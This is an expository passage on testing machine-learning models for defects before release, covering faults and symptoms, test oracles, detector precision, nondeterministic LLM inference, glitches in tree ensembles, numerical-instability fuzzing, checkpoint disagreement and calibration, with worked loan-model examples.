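# Finding defects in machine-learning models before release

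## What counts as a defect in a trained model

A machine-learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from data. Developers write code that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs match recorded examples. The program then uses these weights to produce outputs for new cases. Banks use such models to judge whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to help read scans. Mistakes in these settings can do harm, so developers try to find a model's defects before they release it. They have borrowed much of the method from ordinary software testing, but a model can be defective even when every line of its code is correct.

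### How a model is made

A bank that wants to predict loan defaults might start with data that has one row per past loan. Each row holds features (income, debts, missed payments) and a label that records whether the borrower defaulted. The developers set some rows aside and train a model on the rest. For each training row, the model returns a probability *p* of default. Training minimises the training loss, which measures how far these predictions are from the labels. A common choice is −log(*p*) for a borrower who defaulted and −log(1 − *p*) for one who repaid, averaged over the training rows. For a borrower who defaulted, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

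Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each weight. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls the length of the step. After thousands or millions of steps the loss curve flattens and the developers stop.

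A model can have a low training loss and still do badly on new applicants. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* points out that a model with enough weights can memorise its training rows like a lookup table. So the developers also measure held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on rows from the same source that were not used in training. Careful teams split the held-out rows into a validation set, which they use repeatedly to choose settings such as the learning rate, and a test set, which they use once for the final measurement. They keep the test set separate because picking the best of many settings can overfit the validation set too. If the final accuracy is good enough, the bank releases the model to score real applicants.

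Real projects have more stages than this. *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems* (Nguyen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lists nine, from setting requirements to monitoring after release, and a mistake at any stage can carry into later ones.

### A defective model from correct code

Suppose the bank's loans run for five years, and its database labels every loan that has not yet defaulted "no default", including loans granted last month. Suppose also that the bank began lending online only last year. Almost no online borrower has had time to default, so the trained model rates online applicants as very safe. Nobody made a programming mistake, and the held-out test will not expose the problem because the held-out rows have the same premature labels.

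*Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes a similar case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers trained models to detect the disease from chest scans, but because they used a common set of children's scans as the healthy comparison group, the models learned to tell adults from children.

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines a machine-learning bug as any imperfection that makes a system's actual condition differ from the required one. The bug can be in the data or the framework (the software library that does the training), as well as in the developers' own program.

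### Fault, symptom and failure

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish failures from their causes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the presumed cause of the error. A fault can exist for a long time before it causes an error. A system can also fail while meeting its specification if the specification describes the job badly. This happened with the bank's labels, which recorded "has not defaulted yet" when the bank needed "will not default".

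The meanings of "error" and "fault" vary between fields. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is the trace it leaves in the software, so the error leads to the fault rather than the reverse. In machine learning, "error" usually means a wrong prediction, so "symptom" is a clearer term for a sign that something is wrong. A fault is the cause of a defect, such as a wrong line of training code, a bad setting or corrupted data. A defect is the resulting flaw in the trained model. A symptom is an observable sign of the fault, such as a loss that explodes or a prediction that flips. A failure occurs when the output of a model in use departs from what people needed from it.

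An example with unscaled inputs shows how these are connected. The bank's model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Incomes are around 50,000, while missed payments run from 0 to perhaps 5. Developers normally rescale both to a similar range before training, and the fault here is that somebody forgot to do so.

For this kind of model, the gradient for each weight is the prediction error times the feature's value, so the update to the income weight is tens of thousands of times larger than the update to the weight on missed payments. With an ordinary learning rate of 0.01, a borrower who earns 50,000 and repaid, and whom the untrained model rated at 0.5, lowers the income weight by 250. The next applicant's sum is then about minus 12.5 million, and the predicted probability of default drops to zero for practically everyone, until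 the next defaulter moves it to one. This shows up as a loss curve that jumps up and down.

A developer may well treat the symptom and miss the fault. Cutting the learning rate to one ten-billionth steadies the curve, and the model still learns something about income. But a training step on a borrower with two missed payments now changes the weight on missed payments by only about one ten-billionth. A million such steps in the same direction would bring the weight to 0.0001, so the model effectively ignores missed payments. The failure appears after release, when the model returns a low risk for a well-paid applicant with five missed payments and the bank lends the money.

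A team can also forget to scale a model's inputs after training. Agile Scientific's *Functional but unsafe machine learning* gives an example from geology in which a team trains a model on gamma-ray readings standardised to roughly −3 to +3, then uses it to make a prediction from an unscaled reading of 75. The loss curve and the held-out test can both look normal, since both used scaled data.

Missing preprocessing, which includes missing scaling, is a common fault. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) identified 92 types of fault from 1,059 code changes, bug reports and forum discussions, and from interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. Missing preprocessing was the only type to rank among the five most frequent in both the written material and the interviews. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*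 (2025) lists faults from two benchmark collections, and missing preprocessing recurs there too, usually alongside another fault.

Humbatova's team also asked 21 other developers how much trouble each category had given them. Of those who had encountered arrays of the wrong shape, a fault that often stops the program, 71% said the effort to find and fix it was low. Of those who had encountered problems with training data, 78% said it was high. The survey is small, but the wide gap is plausible because a crash at least points to a line of code. By contrast, one interviewee's program kept running after loading data with its dimensions in the wrong order. Nguyen and colleagues compared the research literature with the same taxonomy and found that 70.3% of the problems raised in the interviews still had no debugging research addressing them.

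### The test oracle problem

To call an output wrong, a tester has to know what the right one would have been. The source of that knowledge is called the test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, compares real oracles with a hypothetical one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no practical oracle is both. Where there is no automatic oracle, a person has to judge each output, which is slow and expensive.

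Machine learning makes it harder to tell whether an output is correct, because people tend to build models for questions they cannot already answer. The bank will have to wait up to five years to learn whether today's applicant defaults, and it will never learn if it turns the applicant down. The held-out labels act as an oracle only for the rows in the table. They can also be wrong about the problem itself, a risk that *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) treats as basic to the field. If the bank recorded its labels too early, checking against them will pass the predictions that should fail.

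*Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* (Hall and Burt, 2019) describes a systematic search for inputs that draw strange responses from a real credit model. The search found strikingly high default probabilities for customers whose two most recent card payments were low. This could be a defect, or low payments could be a good warning sign. Nobody has a table of the correct probabilities, so someone who knows lending has to judge.

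Testers can avoid part of the difficulty by using partial oracles, which check some cases or some properties without requiring the full answer. Testers may not know the correct probability that a loan applicant will default, but they can check that the model's estimate lies between 0 and 1, and it should stay the same if the same application is submitted twice.

### Three defects, and ordinary error

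Three kinds of defect are especially hard to find with a held-out test:

- An **unstable output** is an output of one fixed model that changes when the input is repeated or altered in a way that should not matter, such as a loan decision that flips when the applicant types an address in capitals.
- A **loss-prediction disagreement** is a state in which the training loss looks healthy but the predictions in use are wrong, or worse than the loss suggests.
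- **Underspecified behaviour in an unusual input range** arises where training data was sparse or absent, so that the data did not settle what the model should do and equally good models can disagree.

A defect is different from an occasional wrong prediction. If two loan applicants submit identical forms and only one later loses a job and defaults, no model can be right about both. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) allows for small errors by defining a bug as a prediction whose distance from the true value reaches a limit chosen by the user. If the limit is somewhat more than $10,000, pricing a $100,000 house at $90,000 is acceptable, but pricing it at $50,000 is a bug. This definition works for a single prediction, but it doesn't distinguish a large error caused by bad luck from one that is a sign of something a developer could repair.

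Where a model's mistakes fall is a better clue to a defect than its overall score. *Planning for Mistakes* warns against treating mistakes as random just because accuracy is given as a percentage, since they are often associated with particular features of the input or particular groups of people. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) gives a clear measured example. Its networks' predicted probabilities differed from the true ones by at most 0.0003 bits on average, well within the 0.01 allowed. A separate census of misread inputs in three related networks found 57 of 58 in a single band around certain cutoff values in one network, 289 of 328 in another, and all 87 in the third. The rest lay just below the band.

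Clusters like that suggest a shared cause, which affects how they are repaired. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) argues that many similar bugs lie close to any one machine-learning bug, and that developers fix them by retraining on more data rather than by editing a line of code. But a cluster doesn't prove that the model has a defect. Self-employed applicants, for example, have irregular incomes, so any model may make more errors on them. If better data or a corrected training run removes the cluster, it was a defect, but if nothing removes it, it was probably noise in the world. Little is known about where faults appear. *TopoMap* (2025) found no earlier study of deep-learning faults that had tried to characterise the input regions that trigger them.

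### Judging a detection method

Researchers have built many tools to detect such defects, and some of these tools are themselves machine-learning models. Their scores mean little unless compared with those of a rule-based baseline, which is a fixed, hand-written check or a very simple model that does the same job. For a training run, the baseline might be "raise an alarm if the loss has not fallen in 500 steps". For the loan model, it might be a limit on the incomes the model accepts, or a short formula whose predictions a tester can compare with the model's.

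Comparing a learned detector with a simple baseline matters because some faults are easy to detect. If most of the faulty runs in an experiment end with an exploding loss, a single threshold will catch most of them, and a learned detector with the same score adds only overhead and new ways to fail. Baselines can also win unexpectedly. On specially constructed test cases, the networks with the tiny average error had a worst-case error in probability of about 0.25, compared with 0.188 for a simpler predictor.

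Accuracy is a poor measure for this, because faults are usually rare. In Machine Learning in Production's *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides, 5 people in 10,000 have cancer, and a program that always answers "no cancer" is right 9,995 times and finds nobody. Testers need measures that keep the two kinds of mistake apart:

- **Recall** is the share of faulty cases that raise an alarm.
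- The **false-positive rate** is the share of sound cases that raise an alarm.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that point to a faulty case.

Precision depends on the base rate, meaning how common faults are to begin with. Say that 1% of training runs are faulty, and that a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 10,000 runs:

| | Faulty runs | Sound runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
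| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, a precision of about 15%. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The same detector would have a precision of about 95% on a benchmark where half the runs are faulty, so precision on a balanced benchmark is no guide to precision in a workplace where faults are rare. The developers would have to bring the false-positive rate below about 0.9% to make even half the alarms correct at a 1% base rate.

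The detector may still be worth running, even though its accuracy is 95% and a rule that never raises an alarm would score 99%. An alarm raises the chance of a fault from 1% to 15%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.1%. Many detectors produce a score, and their users choose the threshold for an alarm. A higher threshold usually brings fewer false alarms and more missed faults. The best setting depends on the cost of an engineer's afternoon spent on a false alarm compared with that of a year of bad loans from a missed fault.

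## Outputs that change when they should not

A tester can find unstable outputs with only a partial oracle, by running the model again on the same input or a nearly identical one and comparing the results. For example, the loan model might give an applicant a default probability of 0.30 in the morning and 0.34 in the afternoon for the same form.

A model can give the same applicant a different result even though its weights have not changed. The hardware may have added the same numbers in a different order. If the applicant changed the form slightly, say by a dollar of income, the new value may have crossed a cut-off inside the model. Or a formula in the program may give inaccurate results for certain numbers. Each of these causes needs its own test, and each is sometimes harmless.

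### Repeating the same input

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a short program that shuffles eight numbers 10,000 times and adds them up after each shuffle. The true sum is zero, but the program gets 102 different answers.

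A neural network adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and a graphics processor (GPU) shares this work among many cores. The order in which the cores finish does not normally affect the calculations a language model performs to produce text, although unpredictable finishing order was a common explanation for varying outputs. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

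The main cause turned out to be batching, in which a server processes requests from many users together because this is faster. A large batch has enough separate sums for each core to compute whole ones. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and adds the partial results. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user cannot control what other people send.

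Rounding differences can change the words a language model writes. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every token it could use next. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can swap them. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next step, so two runs that differ in one token may have little in common after it.

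Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", using Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. There were 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

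The fix was to rewrite the kernels, the low-level routines that run on the GPU, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. For matrix multiplication, this meant using the same configuration for every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20%. Attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens, was harder. The usual method splits the sum according to the number of cores it has to fill, so with 1,000 earlier tokens and four cores, it makes four pieces of 250. The new kernel fixes the piece size at 256, so 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

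With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first repeatable version, and 42 once that version had an improved attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, adopted the same approach. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, object that such kernels slow down every request, including those that do not need repeatable answers. They note that the obvious alternative, not batching requests, severely reduces the number a server can handle.

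### Whether a varying answer is a defect

Feynman was born in Queens, which is in New York City, so it does no harm if the answer varies between the two. Variation is more serious when a model reasons at length before answering, because an early difference can change the reasoning that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured how outputs changed with the batch size and with the number and type of GPUs. For one reasoning model with 7 billion weights, accuracy varied by up to 9% and response length by up to 9,000 tokens. If a team changes its model and sees a gain of a few points, the gain could come from running the test on a different server.

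For the loan model, a change in the seventh decimal place is harmless unless the applicant is right at the cut-off for approval. Repeatable kernels would give such an applicant the same decision every time, but they would not make it a better decision. In the Feynman test, the two continuations were presumably nearly tied and would remain so with repeatable kernels, so a small change to the prompt might still switch between them. Repeatability still helps testers reproduce a failure and check whether a repair worked.

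Repeating the input exposed this problem and is a good test for it. The test works better on longer outputs. Since no text made up more than 7.8% of the 1,000, two full texts picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time. If the tester compared only the first 103 tokens, two texts would differ about 1.6% of the time, and it would take around 370 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer version. On an idle test server, the batch size may never change, so the outputs will match every time and the problem will appear only after release. Testers should therefore repeat the input while other requests are running.

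### Glitches in tree ensembles

Many models for tabular data, including credit models, are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree is a series of tests such as "is income at most 40,000?", and each path through the tests ends at a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble, which often has hundreds of trees, adds up the numbers from all of them. Its output stays constant until a feature crosses the cut-off in one of the tests, and then it jumps.

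Some abrupt changes in a model's output are reasonable. If a college admits everyone with a grade above 8.5, applicants with 8.49 and 8.51 will get different answers. It is much harder to defend a model that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts an otherwise identical applicant with 8.65. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this behavior a glitch.

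Their definition uses three inputs, *x*⁻, *x* and *x*⁺, which are identical except in one feature. In that feature the value rises from *x*⁻ to *x* to *x*⁺. If *f* is the model's output, the three inputs form an α-glitch when *f*(*x*) is either below both *f*(*x*⁻) and *f*(*x*⁺) or above both, and

min( |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁻)|, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁺)| ) / |*x*⁺ − *x*⁻| ≥ α.

The numerator is the smaller of the two jumps, and the denominator is the distance over which both happen. A glitch's magnitude is the largest α for which the condition holds, so sharp, narrow spikes have high magnitudes.

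Chandra and colleagues trained an ensemble on a public breast-cancer dataset and found a glitch in a feature that describes dents in the outlines of cells. More dents usually mean a higher risk of cancer. With all other features fixed, the model gave these outputs:

| Mean concave points | Predicted likelihood of malignancy |
|---|---|
| 0.05069 | 0.80 |
| 0.05259 | 0.29 |
| 0.05390 | 0.71 |

Dividing the smaller jump, about 0.42, by the distance, 0.0032, gives a magnitude of about 130. The magnitude depends on the units, so the researchers rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 to compare models. Three oncologists independently confirmed that the behaviour was an anomaly.

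In this example, one of the fixed features, the standard error of the cell radius, is −0.6. A standard error cannot be negative, so no patient could have produced exactly this input. A tree handles −0.6 in the same way as any other value below its lowest cut-off for that feature, so the glitch may well also occur at a small positive value, but a tester would need to check that before treating it as a risk to patients.

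### What a glitch is not

An adversarial example is a particular input, such as a photo, that someone has altered slightly, often in many features at once, to make the model give a wrong answer. The output has to change only once. In a glitch, the output changes and then changes back as a single feature varies. A glitch can exist without an attacker.

Requiring the output to change back excludes ordinary thresholds. A monotonic model, whose output only ever rises (or only ever falls) as a feature increases, can have very steep thresholds but no glitches. In a smooth model, whose output can change by at most *L* per unit of a feature, no glitch can have a magnitude above *L*/2, because the middle input is at best halfway between the outer two. Tree ensembles have no such limit because their outputs can jump.

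*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) defines a related property, sensitivity. A model is sensitive to a feature if changing that feature alone, by any amount, can change the predicted class. One would expect a loan model to be sensitive to income, but sensitivity to a feature such as ethnicity would be alarming. The basic definition also counts switches between two low-confidence predictions, so the paper adds a confidence gap *p*, which requires one prediction to be at least 0.5 + *p* and the other at most 0.5 − *p*.

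Their example is a two-tree model that recommends television shows. Raising one feature from 14 to 17 moves the probability from about 0.25 to 0.67, while raising another from 6 to 8 moves it from almost 1 to almost 0. Only the second change would count with a gap of 0.4. They proved that even the basic question is NP-hard for a single feature and trees only three tests deep, so no known method answers it quickly in every case.

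### Searching for glitches

A glitch can exist only if the ensemble has at least two cut-offs on the same feature, one on each side of the middle input. Large ensembles have plenty of these, but a glitch may appear only for certain combinations of values of the other features. Chandra and colleagues proved that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even with trees four tests deep. Checking a proposed glitch is easy, but finding one can be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle. Their proof turns any puzzle of a standard type into an ensemble that has a sufficiently large glitch exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

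Hard problems of this kind can often be solved in practice. The tool Vikriti translates the search for a glitch into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Variables of 0 or 1 record the result of each test in each tree, and others record which leaf the input reaches. Constraints rule out impossible combinations, such as an income that is below 30,000 but not below 40,000. The program contains three copies of these variables and constraints, one for each input in the glitch. Further constraints require the three inputs to match in every feature but one, and the predicted class to change between the first and second inputs and change back at the third. A standard solver then finds a glitch or proves that there is none.

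The tool found glitches in all 15 models tested, some of which had 1,000 trees. In a bankruptcy model, all 16 features had a glitch. This is partly because the threshold was low, at a magnitude of 0.001 on the rescaled features. The search for the largest glitch took from 0.013 seconds to the 5,000-second limit, which it reached on five models.

Glitches were much less common close to real data. The tool found 34 glitches when it searched the regions surrounding 2,200 test points for one classifier. For two versions of the largest model, it found none near any sampled test point, although a search of the whole input range had found glitches in about 250 features of each. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches occur where training data was scarce, but they have not yet tested this.

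They also compared glitches with the results of a standard robustness check, which looks for any change of class near a test point. For the classifier with 34 glitches, the check found 258 violations. In 35 of these, the training labels also changed nearby, so the violation was expected. In 137 the labels did not change, and in the other 86 there was too little training data nearby to tell. For a diabetes model, 389 of 392 violations were expected. Glitches are thus a more selective warning sign, but checking only for them misses many unexpected violations. One spam classifier had 333 unexpected violations near its test points and no glitches there.

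A simpler check would be to take a real applicant's form, vary one feature and plot the output. For a tree ensemble, this can find every glitch in that feature for that applicant. The tester lists every cut-off on the feature and tries one value in each gap between them, which takes at most a few thousand predictions for an ensemble of a few hundred shallow trees. The solver is worth the extra effort when the tester wants to cover applicants who are not in the data, or to prove that no glitch exists. Chandra and colleagues did not compare their tool with this check, but they did try random sampling. Between 0.6% and 35% of the 10,000 points sampled per model broke monotonicity, often for good reasons.

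Someone who knows the field has to look at each glitch, because the model's behavior may be justified. A medical risk can be lowest in the middle of a range and higher on both sides. Applicants who state an income of exactly 50,000 may be guessing, and a model could be right to treat them differently from those who state 49,800 or 50,200. But a cancer risk that falls by half and then recovers over a tiny change in cell shape has no such explanation.

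### Calculations that break down

Some functions give bad results on particular inputs, however carefully the developers trained the model. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the exponential function overflows to infinity above about 88.7. Dividing zero by zero returns a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which then spreads through later calculations. These failures are easy to recognise, but a wrong result that looks like an ordinary number is harder to notice. For example, the remainder after dividing 1,933,053,808 by 53 is 19, but a 32-bit floating-point calculation gives 35, because the nearest number the format can store is 16 higher.

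*Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and computing it involves dividing by their lengths. To avoid dividing by zero, PyTorch replaced any length below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸. For a list of length about 0.92 × 10⁻⁸, this lowered the similarity from 0.91 to 0.84. A program that used the similarity to calculate the cost of moving resources then returned 0.16 instead of 0.09.

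A programmer can guard the exponential function with a one-line assertion, a check that stops the program if the input is too large. But Sharmin and colleagues could work out the dangerous inputs by hand for only 11 of the 61 unstable functions in their database. So they trained a classifier for each of 25 functions and called each classifier a soft assertion. It takes the values about to enter the function and returns "increase", "decrease" or "no change", depending on how they would have to change to make the function fail.

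The training examples come from testing the function in isolation. If it works on −1 but fails when the tester raises the input to 5, −1 is labeled "increase" and 5 is labeled "no change". The researchers used six kinds of oracle to decide what counts as a failure. Some only check for infinities, NaN or values outside a known range. Others compare the result with one from a rewritten formula, a more stable algorithm, another library or a calculation with more digits.

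The soft assertion then guides a fuzzer, a program that feeds generated inputs to other software to find failures. Suppose an application doubles its input and passes the result to the exponential function. The fuzzer starts with a random input, say 10, so the function receives 20 and the soft assertion returns "increase". The fuzzer uses the gradient to work out how the function's input depends on the application's input. Here the gradient is 2, so to raise the function's input by 10, the fuzzer raises the application's input by 5. It repeats this, using earlier attempts to narrow the range, until time runs out or the function fails, which happens at an application input of about 44.4.

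The classifiers were not very accurate. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was between 0.61 and 0.67 depending on the size of the inputs. This matters less because the fuzzer runs the function and checks the result with an oracle before it reports a bug. A wrong prediction of "no change" wastes some time but does not raise a false alarm.

Sharmin and colleagues tried their fuzzer and five others on 79 programs with known numerical bugs and on 15 real applications from the code-sharing site GitHub:

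| Tool | Known bugs found (of 79) | Bugs found in real applications |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Assertion Fuzzer | 79 | 13 |
| RANUM | 79 | 3 |
| GRIST | 78 | 3 |
| Atheris | 25 | 3 |
| PyFuzz | 24 | 3 |
| Hypothesis | 23 | 3 |

RANUM and GRIST are specialised tools for numerical bugs, with hand-written failure conditions for a few functions. They matched or nearly matched the soft assertions on the known bugs, so the soft assertions' advantage on the real applications probably comes largely from covering more functions. The last three tools are general-purpose fuzzers, the closest in the experiment to simply varying the input, and they found fewer than a third of the known bugs. Of the 92 failures that the soft assertions exposed, 88 were infinities or NaN, which a simple rule would have recognised, so the hard part was finding an input that produced them.

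Developers had confirmed one of the 13 new bugs by publication. Some of the others may never matter in practice. A service whose vectors always have ordinary lengths will not encounter the cosine problem, and a range check on inputs can reject extreme values. An infinity that stops the program is also less dangerous than a wrong number that looks normal.

One of the 13 was in TumorScope, a network that detects tumours in brain scans. It gave several scans with visible tumours a score just under 0.5, which meant "no tumour". Sharmin and colleagues traced this to the method that sets the network's random weights before training. They say poor starting weights made one layer produce mostly negative values, which the next step turned into zeros, so little information about the scan reached the output. After they switched to another method, the network scored four of these scans between 0.75 and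 0.97.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because new starting weights mean a new training run and so a different model, and separately trained models can disagree for many reasons. Showing that the starting method caused the problem would require training the network several times with each method. All three general-purpose fuzzers also triggered the problem, the slowest in 32 seconds, so finding it did not require a soft assertion. An even simpler check, printing the scores for a few dozen scans, might have been enough. The faulty scores that the researchers list all lie between 0.498 and 0.500, and a developer would probably have wondered why they were so similar.

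### Disagreement between training checkpoints

Developers often save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, during training. If the prediction for an input keeps changing from one checkpoint to the next, the final prediction may be unreliable too. Unlike instability in a finished model, these changes occur between versions with different weights, but they also help identify inputs for which the model's prediction changes easily.

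Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, turns the idea into a score. For an input *x* and checkpoints numbered 1 to *T*,

*g*(*x*) = Σₜ (*t*/*T*)ᵏ · *a*ₜ(*x*),

where *a*ₜ is 1 if checkpoint *t* predicts a different class from the final model and 0 if it predicts the same one. For models that predict a quantity, *a*ₜ is the size of the difference. The exponent *k* gives more weight to late disagreements. With ten checkpoints and *k* = 2, a single disagreement at checkpoint 2 adds 0.04 to the score, and one at checkpoint 9 adds 0.81. Values of *k* between 1 and 3 worked best. The model then declines to answer when the score is above a threshold, and a person can take over.

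A simple alternative is to decline whenever the model's highest class probability is low. Rabanser compared the two methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, with a model that was right 75.1% of the time. When each method rejected the 10% of photos it rated least reliable, accuracy on the rest rose to 80.4% with the checkpoint score and 78.2% with the probability threshold. The test set has 10,000 photos, so these figures imply that the model had got about 730 of the 1,000 photos rejected by the checkpoint score wrong (a precision of 73%), compared with about 530 for the threshold (53%). The checkpoint score therefore caught 29% of the model's errors (its recall), and the threshold caught 21%. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with 10 classes, the accuracies were almost the same, at 96.5% with the checkpoint score and 96.4% with the threshold.

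Training ten separate models and averaging their predictions did about as well as the checkpoint score, with 80.2% on CIFAR-100 and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, but it requires ten training runs instead of one. Rabanser and Thudi (2025) emphasise in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* that the checkpoint method also leaves the training procedure unchanged. It does need storage for the checkpoints and a prediction from each one for every new input. Ten checkpoints were enough when the model rejected no more than about 30% of inputs. A bank that buys a finished model without its checkpoints cannot use the method, though it can still repeat and vary inputs.

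A model can get a high score even when its code and data are fine. If two classes overlap in the real world, each batch of training data may pull the model in a different direction, so its predictions keep changing. Wrong predictions can also get a low score. With the bank's premature labels, for example, the checkpoints would probably settle on "safe" for online borrowers early in training and stay there, so the score would be close to zero even for those who go on to default.

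## When the training loss and the predictions disagree

A loan model's training log can show a loss that falls smoothly and settles at a low value, while the released model gives poor predictions. The log may be perfectly accurate. It just records something different from what the bank needs to know:

| What the training loss measures | What the bank needs to know |
|---|---|
| The probability the model gives to the label | Whether the decision is right |
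| Results on rows used in training | Results on new applicants |
| The output of the training program | The output of the released program |
| Agreement with recorded labels | Agreement with what borrowers really do |

In a loss-prediction disagreement, the training loss looks healthy but the predictions do not. Each row of the table lists a possible cause, and developers can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. For example, they can run the training program on held-out data to see whether unfamiliar applicants are causing the errors, then run the released program on the same data to see whether the software is causing them.

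### Loss, accuracy and calibration

Training cannot directly reduce the number of wrong decisions, because a tiny change in one weight usually changes no decisions, which leaves no gradient to follow. Training therefore minimises a stand-in, usually the logarithmic loss from the bank example, which is called cross-entropy.

Suppose two models each score four applicants and predict whichever outcome has a probability above 0.5:

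| | Probabilities given to the true outcomes | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.51 | 100% |
| Model B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.4 | 0.27 | 75% |

Model A has a loss of −log(0.6), or 0.51, on each prediction. Model B has a loss of only 0.05 on each of its three confident predictions and 0.92 on its mistake, for an average of 0.27. A team that compares losses will therefore choose B, even though A is more accurate.

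Cross-entropy depends on calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match real frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives applicants a 10% chance of default, about 10% of them default. If a group of applicants defaults with frequency *q*, predicting *p* for each of them gives an average loss of −*q* log(*p*) − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Accuracy is the same whether the model gives the true outcome a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Model A was right about all four applicants at a stated confidence of 60%. If that continued over thousands of applicants, the model would be underconfident, but four are too few to tell.

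Overconfidence can make the validation loss get worse during training even as accuracy improves. Suppose that halfway through, a model gives its preferred outcome a probability of 0.8 and is right on 80 of 100 validation rows, for a validation loss of 0.50. By the end, it gives its preferred outcome 0.99 and is right on 82, but the loss has risen to 0.84 because confident mistakes add so much to it. The later model is a little better for a bank that only wants a yes or a no, but much worse for one that uses the probabilities to set interest rates.

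To test calibration, a developer can sort held-out predictions into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average prediction in each band with the share of borrowers who defaulted. Each band needs plenty of rows, because with 100 rows and a true default rate of 10%, chance alone typically moves the observed share by about three percentage points. If the model ranks applicants well but its probabilities are off, a simple correction fitted to the held-out predictions often fixes the probabilities without retraining.

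The test is valid only if the model is run with the same settings it will have after release. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined a method that returns a set of answers large enough to contain the right one a chosen share of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the sets contained the right answer 90.1% of the time, averaged over eight models, when the text-generation settings were the same in calibration and use. When the settings differed, the average fell to 84.2%, and to 71.9% for the worst pairs of settings. On easier common-sense questions, the average fell below the target for only one of the eight models.

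### Training and validation results that drift apart

A model overfits when it learns details of the training rows that do not recur in new ones. The training loss keeps falling, but the validation loss eventually begins to rise. Both losses are in an ordinary training log, so overfitting is the easiest cause of the disagreement to see.

A one-line rule can watch for it. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, used a flag that switches on after any epoch (a full pass through the training data) in which

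|training accuracy − validation accuracy| ≥ 0.1.

A run counts as mismatched if the flag is on in at least one epoch. The rule comes from DEFault, an earlier fault-diagnosis tool, and uses only two numbers that most training programs already print.

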